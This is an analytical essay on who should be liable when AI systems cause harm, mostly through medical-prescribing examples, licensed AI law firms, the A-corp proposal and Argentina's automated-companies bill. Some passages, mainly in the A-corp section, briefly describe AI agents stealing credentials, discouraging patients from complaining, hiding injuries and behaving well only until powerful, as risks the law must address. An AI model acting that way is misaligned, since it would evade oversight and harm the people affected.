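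A developer could protect itself by refusing to sell to hospitals that lack a dose check, or by charging them more. But it would have to know how each hospital had set up the model, and a hospital with open weights would not need its permission. A more reliable rule would require the developer to compensate patients first, then let it recover a share from any hospital that had ignored a cheap safeguard. Patients would not have to wait for their money while the developer and the hospital argued over the size of that share, which might take years.

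## Making the deployer accountable

A patient injured by a hospital group's AI will usually find the hospital group more easily than the developer. The group also made many of the choices that led to the injury, including whether the AI would renew prescriptions, which patients could use it, what instructions it would follow and whether anything would check the dose. It hears from patients when something goes wrong, and it can switch the service off immediately without asking the developer. The deployer is an obvious choice if whoever could have prevented an injury should pay for it.

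The argument is weaker for a small deployer. Suppose a clinic with three doctors uses the same service to renew two methotrexate prescriptions a week. A version that writes "daily" 1% of the time will make about one error a year there. One odd prescription would not show the clinic a pattern, and the clinic cannot inspect the model. It may soon know even less about the software it buys. According to Nonalgorithmic, from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool works and performs.

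If the developer replaces the model version overnight without telling anyone, the clinic's careful tests from March no longer apply. It would be unfair to blame the clinic for failing to predict the change, but it could reasonably be expected to notice. At one cent an answer, the clinic could send the model 300 invented methotrexate renewals every night for $3. If the new version wrongly writes "daily" in 1% of them, at least one such error will very probably appear on the first night, and simple software can spot it. A medical association could write one set of test cases for all its members, though invented patients may not trigger every fault that real ones do.

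### Treating the AI as an employee

Under vicarious liability, employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose, the patient has to show that the nurse was negligent, worked for the hospital and was doing her job at the time. The hospital must then pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised her well.

The same rule does not apply when an AI injures a patient. The hospital can be vicariously liable only for a breach of legal duty, such as the nurse's, and software has no legal duties. If the rule did apply, it would help the patient, who would not have to find out whether the fault came from the model's training or the hospital's instructions.

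A legislature could fix this by telling courts to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been negligent. That question is easy to answer when the AI prescribes daily methotrexate for arthritis, since the drug should be taken weekly. The harder problem is that the reasons for making employers pay for their employees' mistakes apply less well to software. A hospital can retrain a nurse or move her to other work, but it cannot retrain a model it rents. A nurse's bad habits also affect only her own patients, while one bad update to a model could make the hospital liable to patients in every department at once.

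The hospital might also argue that the AI is more like an outside contractor. American hospitals often use this defence for doctors who are not their employees, but courts can reject it if the patient reasonably believed the doctor worked for the hospital. Someone who writes to the hospital through its website at night has good reason to believe the hospital is answering.

### Companies that blame the AI

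Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot suggested that he could book a flight to the funeral and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

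Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal's summary of the airline's position: "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected that idea. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also thought that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages.

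The tribunal did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee, because it found the airline itself negligent. But the decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision also does not settle how much testing would have been enough. If the chatbot gave other bereaved travellers the same advice, each would have had to bring a separate claim for a few hundred dollars, and most people would not bother.

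California's AB 316 bans a similar defence, that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed it in October 2025 (Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the ban applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it covers the hospital as well as the developer.

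The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. The ban removes one excuse but does not make anybody liable, so a patient still has to prove, for example, that the hospital failed to take ordinary care. The hospital can still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the injury. It can also blame other companies, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Deployers could claim that a mistake was unforeseeable as a more respectable version of the forbidden excuse. If an AI prescribes a patient her dog's dose of thyroid medicine, the hospital may say that nobody could have predicted such a strange mistake. The patient has a good answer, because courts usually ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Any hospital that lets software prescribe can foresee that it will sometimes get a dose wrong.

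### Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

Hospitals already have some duties separate from those of their staff. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost a leg after a doctor put it in a badly fitted cast. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury hold the hospital liable for its own failures, including having too few trained nurses to notice that the leg was losing circulation. A similar duty for AI would have three stages.

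Before launch, the hospital would test the service with its own instructions and records, which the developer may never see. The tests would include drugs for which a wrong dose can kill. While the service ran, the hospital would record which version wrote each prescription and count errors separately for high-risk drugs. It would give somebody on every shift the authority to stop part of the service. In the earlier example, the hospital took 40 days to stop the methotrexate error, and 50 patients were injured. If it had taken five days, the expected number of injured patients would have been about six.

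This is fairer to a careful hospital than vicarious liability, because the hospital pays only if it neglected one of these duties. It is worse for a patient whose injury no reasonable test would have prevented, because he would have to prove a claim against the developer or bear the loss himself. Even a patient with a good claim needs evidence of what the hospital did, and the hospital holds most of it.

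Utah's draft bill of 24 November 2026 would create some of that evidence before anyone is injured. Nonalgorithmic lists what a hospital would have to write down for every AI tool:

- which version is running
- how independently the tool acts
- which patients it is used on
- who may act on its output, and when a clinician must step in
- who hears about failures
- who answers legal claims

The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. A large hospital should already have most of these answers somewhere. A small clinic might copy them from the vendor's brochure, and it can name the current version only if the developer tells it about updates. Requiring developers to give notice of each update would make the clinic's duty much easier to meet.

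### Garfield.Law, a licensed AI law firm

A regulator can also license the organisation and make named managers answer for everything its software does, as the Cicero Institute proposes for medicine. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) already does this for law in England and Wales. It has authorised Garfield.Law, which it calls the first purely AI-based firm to provide regulated legal services there. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* dates the licence to 14 March 2025.

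Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The client uploads an invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor is solvent, then drafts a letter. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a polite reminder cost £2 at launch and a formal letter before legal action cost £7.50. If the debtor still refuses to pay, Garfield can prepare the claim and support the client through to trial.

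The approval took eight months. The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Because language models sometimes invent court cases, the SRA also made sure the system could not propose case law. The client has to approve every step. This is a good check on the facts, but not always on the law. A plumber using the system, for example, knows whether a customer paid but may not notice a legal mistake.

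The Law Gazette describes the limits on case law and autonomy as conditions of Garfield's approval, but the public register lists only general conditions for licensed firms, and none about AI. A client who looked Garfield up there would learn that it may conduct litigation but not what its software is forbidden to do. The SRA could easily add these limits to the register.

#### A manager with control

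Named solicitors are responsible for all of Garfield's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The register lists Philip Young, the firm's co-founder, as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. The firm has less internal scrutiny than it would if two people held these roles, although small law firms with human lawyers often combine them too.

Unlike a doctor who has 32 seconds to approve each of an AI's answers, Young can change the software, hire more reviewers or stop taking clients, so he is much less likely to become a moral crumple zone. The licence also stays with the firm when its software changes, so if the SRA withdrew it, Garfield could not keep operating by switching to a new model.

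The SRA requires every firm it regulates to carry a minimum level of insurance, which should be plenty for one lost claim of £10,000. But if a software fault made Garfield miss the deadline in 600 such claims, the losses could reach £6 million, and the insurer might argue that they all counted as one insurance claim. A regulator that licenses AI firms should therefore base the minimum on the number of clients one fault could affect.

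At launch, Young said he was checking all the documents the system generated and planned to check only a sample once he was confident in them. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a year later, a lawyer still checked documents before the firm issued them if language models had helped to create them. Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely needed to change anything and that the human reviewer "might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right, since reviewers can introduce errors too, but reviewers who have stopped paying attention also change very little. To find out whether its reviewers would catch errors, Garfield would have to plant some in the drafts.

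#### Results so far

Garfield's clients had started more than 600 claims by the middle of 2026, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. These figures come from Garfield itself and do not show how many claims failed because of the software, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

Garfield's first victory at trial came in May 2026, when a freelance HR consultant won £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court. The system prepared the case, including four witness statements, and a human barrister argued it. Legal Cheek reports that the client paid about £400 in fees, while her opponent had both a solicitor and a barrister. The case shows how cheap such help can be, but it is weaker evidence of the quality of the AI's legal work, because the central issue was an oral agreement and the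 outcome probably depended a good deal on the barrister and the witnesses.

The SRA has since authorised other firms that rely heavily on technology. LawFairy, approved in February 2026, applies fixed rules to immigration cases and flags questions of judgement for a human. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that in November the firm completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who wanted a UK visa. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, doubts whether existing complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. An investigator can trace how a system with fixed rules reached its answer, but this is much harder with a language model.

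To answer for its software, a firm also needs to know what that software is doing. Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026) argues that AI brings closer scrutiny of whether firms can prove they controlled the systems they used. A firm that rents a model and never learns about updates to it would have trouble proving that control.

Many companies can avoid all this by staying unregulated. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the British government praised four companies for using AI to improve access to justice, three of them unregulated. In England and Wales, anyone may give general legal advice, and only certain work, such as conducting litigation, requires authorisation. A tenant who gets bad advice from an unregulated chatbot may have no named solicitor to complain about and no compulsory insurance to claim on.

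### Utah's controller clause

Utah's draft would make it much easier for patients to sue the companies behind a medical AI. Its controller clause applies to systems that act before a clinician reviews the output, including those that follow an approved written protocol. The draft would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, so a patient could sue them for malpractice. According to Nonalgorithmic, controllers would include the developer and anyone else who can set up, direct, limit or switch off the system.

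The clause would close the gap in vicarious liability by making the company itself the provider, so a patient would not need to show that the software committed a wrong. The draft would also stop the state from waiving malpractice liability in its agreements with AI companies.

But the definition is very broad. Nonalgorithmic points out that the text does not rule out a hospital that configures the system. On a plain reading, it could also cover the three-doctor clinic that only switched the service on, or a cloud company whose servers run the model. The definition could even discourage some companies from keeping an off switch, since being able to disable the system is one of the things that makes them controllers. Legislators could remove that incentive by making companies liable for not keeping one.

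#### A $1 million award

The patient could recover the full amount from any controller. Utah law ordinarily makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, so this would be a large change.

Suppose an app company builds a prescription service on a developer's model, and a hospital offers it to patients. The service seriously injures a patient, and a jury awards $1 million for medical costs and lost earnings. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the app company, 30% on the developer and 10% on the hospital. The app company is insolvent and uninsured. Under the draft, the patient could collect the whole $1 million from the hospital, which would then try to recover some of it from the developer. How much the hospital recovered would depend on its contracts and the rules for dividing the loss.

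| Rule | Patient receives | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital pays in full, then recovers only the developer's own share | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital pays in full, and the two divide the app company's share in proportion to their fault | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |
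| Hospital pays in full but had promised to cover the developer's losses | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The third rule seems the fairest. The developer was three times as much at fault as the hospital, so it pays $450,000 of the app company's $600,000 share and the hospital pays $150,000. The patient gets the full award either way, which is the clause's main advantage. Under the ordinary rule, he would lose $600,000 because a company he never chose had run out of money.

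To recover anything from the developer, the hospital has to show that the developer was partly at fault. It needs the same evidence the patient would have needed, but a hospital can usually get it more easily. In *Policy Work*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it aims for a rule that puts responsibility "where the real decision was made". Under the controller clause, that would happen only in the hospital's later claim, after the patient had collected from whoever could pay.

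The delay matters more when the same fault injures many people. If 50 patients each won $1 million, a hospital that was 10% at fault could have to pay $50 million before it recovered anything. A large hospital group might be able to afford that, but a small clinic would close, and the patients it hadn't paid would have to collect from the developer.

Some states set a threshold to protect defendants with a small share of the fault. In Texas, for example, a defendant generally owes the whole award only if it is more than 50% at fault. In this case, only the insolvent app company would be over 50%, so the patient would again recover $400,000. Utah would do better to require app companies to carry enough insurance before they treat anyone, and to ban contracts that make the hospital cover the developer's share.

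Congress may also change who counts as a developer. Baker Donelson's *AI governance in health care* reports that under a discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, a hospital that "substantially modified" an AI system could be liable as a developer. If the hospital and the original developer both contributed to an injury, each could be liable for the full damages. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own patients' records might well meet that definition. A hospital that only added an instruction to check methotrexate doses is a less clear case, and Congress should exclude it, because hospitals would otherwise have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

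## Making each AI agent accountable

Suing a developer or deployer is worthwhile only if the patient can find the company and the company still has money. Some legal scholars and legislators therefore want to make each AI agent accountable as well. Their proposals are of three kinds: a record that identifies the agent, a bond or insurance policy that pays for harm the agent causes, and legal duties or assets of the agent's own.

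### What each adds when a company is already liable

Suppose a small app company runs an agent that renews prescriptions. The agent gets a dose wrong, and the injured patient has a claim worth $433,000. The company is liable but has only $100,000 in the bank.

With a record, the patient can identify whom to sue and her lawyer has evidence of what the agent did, but the record doesn't increase the $100,000. If the company's name is on the prescription label, she could have found the company without the record.

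A bond is money that a company deposits, or that another firm guarantees, to pay for harm. If a company has $100,000 and a guarantor backs a $50,000 bond, an injured patient can collect $150,000. If the company instead deposits $50,000 of its own cash, the total is still $100,000, but the bond reserves half of it for injured patients if the company goes bankrupt. Insurance is similar to a guarantee, except that the company normally has to repay a guarantor but not an insurer.

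Legal duties would let a court find that the agent itself broke the law, and if the agent had its own assets, the court could take them. Those assets would give the patient extra protection if the company still owed whatever its agent could not pay. But if the law treated the agent as a separate person and excused the company, a patient with a claim against an agent that has $20,000 could not collect from the company's $100,000.

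### A $50,000 bond and 100 copies

Suppose an agent has a $50,000 bond, and a bad update causes 100 copies of it to do $5 million of harm in total. The payout depends on whether the law requires one bond for all the copies or one for each.

| Bond rule | How the harm happens | Bonds pay | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all copies | Any way | $50,000 | 1% |
| One for each copy | Every copy causes $50,000 of harm | $5,000,000 | 100% |
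| One for each copy | Ten copies cause all of it | $500,000 | 10% |
| One for each copy | The company gives all the work to one long-running copy | $50,000 | 1% |

One bond per copy covers all the harm only if the copies cause equal amounts of it. It also gives the company a reason to use fewer copies for the same work. The company could also run the 100 copies one after another and transfer the same $50,000 from each to the next before any patient has had time to sue. The regulator could prevent this by holding each bond until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. But if every conversation counts as a copy, a service with a million conversations a day would have to put up $50 billion a day.

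A single bond for all copies is affordable, but a company can easily escape it by registering again. Once claims have used up the bond, the company has paid one cent for every dollar of harm, and it can register the same weights under a new name with a new $50,000 bond and a clean record.

Splitting a business into several companies is an old way to limit what victims can collect. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance that the law required. The state's highest court ruled that this division was not enough to make the owner personally liable. An owner of AI agents could do the same with 100 companies, without needing a physical asset such as a cab for each one.

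A better rule would base the bond on the number of cases. If the 100 copies each handled 1,000 renewals, $5 million of cover would come to $50 per renewal, and that rate would be the same whether the company used one copy or 100. The regulator would also have to attach unpaid claims to the owner and to any later registration of the same weights. These changes would largely turn the bond on the agent into a requirement that the company carry enough insurance, and insurers would still be wary because one fault could lead to so many claims.

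### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues have the most detailed plan for giving AI agents assets that a court can take. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves when they formed it, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it appeared in the public record.

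Suppose the prescription service became an A-corp. The owner would give an AI manager a secret key for signing the company's actions. The manager could then issue other AIs tokens, which are digital certificates that grant narrower powers. One instance might be allowed only to read pharmacy records, another to renew listed drugs without changing the dose, and a third to spend up to $100. A pharmacy that received a renewal would check the signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second, and the check would fail if the instance had exceeded its powers.

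Anything signed with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not argue, as an ordinary employer sometimes can, that an employee was acting outside the job, because the law would recognise no separate employee inside it. A court would therefore never have to decide whether 400 instances were one agent or 400. If one instance wrote a harmful prescription, the patient would sue the A-corp, and the court could seize its money, including what it uses to pay for computing.

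Arbel and colleagues would treat the owners like those of other companies. Owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable if they left the company with too little money, mixed its money with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. Someone who negligently built the AI could also be liable. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules for owners if experience shows a need for them.

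They don't expect enough companies to sign up voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with its operator, and some customers would rather not know who is behind a cheap service. They think the law should eventually require any AI that takes significant public actions to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to check its credentials. A milder law could start with fields such as finance and healthcare.

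### Why the AI managers are supposed to behave

Tracing an A-corp to its owner is the easy part of the plan. The bolder claim is that the threat of losing assets would turn each A-corp into a single, coherent agent that the law can deter. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it.
2. The law can take these away from an A-corp that causes harm.
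3. The AI manager will therefore avoid harm, and will share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
4. A-corps whose AIs work against each other will run out of money, so the ones that survive will be coherent.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the third step with two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the company's key, it may let the Copenhagen copy look for a taxi to the airport, but it would be foolish to let that copy buy the tickets. It could grant more powers as the Copenhagen copy proved reliable. Human founders do much the same when they choose partners and hire clerks.

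#### Do agents value future resources?

An AI has a reason to protect next year's money only if its goal will last until then, even though it needs a computer to run on today. The warehouse and vending-machine businesses that Arbel and colleagues use as examples have lasting goals, but an instance that renews one prescription may not. If that instance skips a safety check to finish sooner and a court fines the company a year later, the fine cannot affect anything the instance was trying to do.

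The incentive would be stronger for a long-lived manager that wanted to keep the service running. But many safety researchers fear an AI with lasting goals and its own budget, because it might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it should do so where courts can see and seize them. They add that a legal way to gain resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reason to help stop one that turned against the legal order.

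Owners could weaken the incentive by taking the profits as dividends every month, which would leave the manager with little to protect. Arbel and colleagues suggest in a footnote that owners might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets on goals of their own, though patients might reasonably want to know what those goals are.

An agent might also get resources by stealing them. OpenAI's models stole credentials in July 2026, and an agent that can do that may be able to steal computing time too. A court cannot threaten to confiscate resources that the agent never legally owned.

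#### Do sanctions change what they do?

Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models change their choices as the legal penalties change. It is useful evidence that models can take a penalty into account when told about it, but weaker evidence about an agent that is hours into a task and has been told nothing about the law.

No penalty can deter an error that the agent doesn't know it is making. A version that has learned to treat methotrexate as a daily drug will write "daily" however large the fine. But the fine might give the AI manager a reason to buy a dose check or test its subordinates on drugs taken weekly. A hospital's human managers already have that incentive if the hospital is liable, so the A-corp is most useful where no human can supervise.

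Even an AI manager that responded perfectly to sanctions might take too little care. Suppose an A-corp has $50,000 in assets and a 10% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. A $20,000 dose check would remove that risk. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the check is clearly worthwhile for society. But the company cannot lose more than $50,000, so its expected loss is only $5,000, and the manager's best choice is to skip the check. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. A more rational manager would make the problem worse. The remedy is to require more capital or insurance as the A-corp takes on more patients. Arbel and colleagues also mention licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record.

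An agent that responds to penalties may also respond to the chance of getting caught. The signed log would show which token approved a prescription, but not whether the agent had persuaded a patient not to complain. A regulator would need evidence from outside the company, such as reports from pharmacists.

#### Do bad companies fail before they do harm?

Bankruptcy removes a badly run A-corp only after it has lost its money, and patients may be harmed before then. In the earlier methotrexate example, 50 patients suffered injuries in 40 days, but their lawsuits would probably take years. Until a court ordered payment, an A-corp that skipped its safety checks would look more efficient than its careful rivals and might take customers from them.

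The surviving A-corps would have coherent goals, but those goals could still be harmful. For example, an A-corp whose AIs all agree to defraud patients could do very well as long as its profits exceeded its fines.

Selection also depends on variety among firms. If 1,000 A-corps all use the same AI version as their manager, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and there may be no better-run competitor to replace the ones that fail. Human-run firms are more varied, which is partly why competition among them works.

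The paper also says it will answer objections about one-time catastrophes and criminals who switch identities, but its replies do not address either directly. It does argue in a footnote that AIs are unlikely to create huge numbers of A-corps because each costs money to register and fund, and that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. This is a fair point about convenience, but software could handle the extra paperwork. If registration cost $100, an owner with $5 million could divide it among 100 A-corps for $10,000 and expose only $50,000 to each lawsuit. To prevent this, courts would have to treat the 100 companies as one business more readily than New York's court did with the taxis.

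### Duties without rights

Law-following AI is a rival plan in which developers would build agents that refuse to break the law for the people they work for. It does not depend on an agent's fear of losing money. O'Keefe (2025) explains a difficulty with this plan in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*: laws impose duties on persons, so an AI at present has no legal duties to follow.

One solution is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach and acknowledges that it is easy to adopt because it needs no new legal category. He nevertheless prefers what he calls the actual approach, in which the law gives AI agents real duties but no rights.

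The strongest reason to make each agent accountable is that agents may do things no human could, such as copy themselves, erase their own memories or predict almost perfectly what a copy will think. Suppose two competing pharmacies set their prices with copies of one model. Without exchanging messages, each copy might keep its price high because it can predict that the other will reason the same way. Price-fixing law applies to agreements between separate parties, and the fictive approach of asking what two human pharmacists would have done doesn't help much, since they could not have predicted each other's reasoning so well. The fictive approach also cannot handle a law written only for AIs, because no human could break it.

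Real duties would also close the gap in vicarious liability, because a court could find the agent negligent and make the hospital pay. The agent would not need property or a right to sue. *Law-Following AI* (2025), the full article by O'Keefe and three colleagues, takes no position on whether AI agents should later have rights as well.

This plan avoids the A-corp's most doubtful assumption, because the agent refuses to break the law even if nobody could punish it. But it depends on the developer's training, which may fail, and on the agent recognising that an action is illegal. It would do more to stop an agent from forging a prescription than from making an honest mistake in one. It also provides no money for compensation, so the patient still needs a solvent company or an insurer.

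### The case for keeping responsibility with humans

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think the law does not need to make AI programs defendants. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that because these programs have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold responsible the people and companies that design and use them.

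Arbel and colleagues answer with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. They argue that it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the deaths simply by not carrying it out. They say the same of an AI whose goals its owner neither knows nor shares.

The comparison is less convincing for a hospital's AI. Walmart cannot inspect an employee's thoughts or test 10,000 copies of him before he starts work. A developer can do this with a model, though imperfectly, and can stop every copy it runs. If the developer pays for all the harm, it has a reason to test the model and stop copies when necessary. The Walmart example fits better when no capable company is responsible for the agent, such as when somebody sets an open-weight model running and abandons it. But nobody is likely to have registered that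 agent as an A-corp, so the law would have to stop it where it needs somebody's cooperation, such as at banks, pharmacies and sellers of computing power.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies controlled by software would be especially useful to criminals, and wanted the law to prohibit them. One worry was that they could move to whichever jurisdiction had the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that a large country could require agents to register before selling to its residents or using its computers. Registration would do little to stop a fraud that takes payment in cryptocurrency and runs on stolen computers.

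In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to compensate people injured by robots. These included a registration number for each robot, compulsory insurance with a compensation fund, and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to pay for any damage they caused.

The last idea drew most of the criticism. In 2018, more than 150 experts in fields such as robotics and law signed an open letter against it. They objected that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that a company can be a legal person because humans represent and direct it. The first objection is much weaker now, but the second still holds. The Parliament itself said in October 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

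### Argentina's companies without humans

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would have gone further than the A-corp. The bill would replace the country's 1972 companies law and allow "automated companies" run by AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, Milei explained in a *Financial Times* opinion article of 4 June that such companies could have human shareholders but would not need any.

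The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that this would remove the accountable human from a company's decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI firms are riskier than human ones, victims have even more need for a company with identifiable assets. This is a good argument for requiring AI companies to hold assets, but registering a company does not by itself give it any.

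Milei also accused Harari of inconsistency. Harari had said that an AI would be reckless because nobody can send it to prison, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei concluded that AI firms would probably be more cautious than human ones. But both claims could be true. An AI trying to avoid bankruptcy at all costs might obey every law, or it might hide an injury that could bankrupt it. Nobody has run enough AI firms to know which is more likely.

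The original bill required more human involvement than Milei's pitch suggested. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that even the bill's most autonomous type of company, which would keep its records on a blockchain, needed a human legal representative. It also needed a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules applied. Because the promoter's liability covered only obligations at formation, a patient injured three years later might get little help from the promoter.

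Arbel and colleagues wrote in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the bill rightly made a company's assets available to people its AI had harmed, but gave those people no way to find out which company's AI it was. An automated company would have to state in its charter that it was automated and put "Automatizada" in its name, but the bill had no registry of agents, no digital keys and no rule that owners identify themselves.

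Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think companies with no human participation would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled, and the government's allies revived it on 11 August despite continuing criticism (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Eight days later, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the government had given up on such companies.

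Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, said the new text would require somebody to be responsible for each automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the responsible party could be a human or another company, provided it was competent to control the automated systems. The bill was still in committee on 20 August. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, has "human responsibility" in its title and also covers identifying companies' real owners.

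If the Senate lets another company take responsibility, an automated business could name one with no money and no employees. The senators could prevent this by requiring that company to have adequate insurance and a human owner on the public record.
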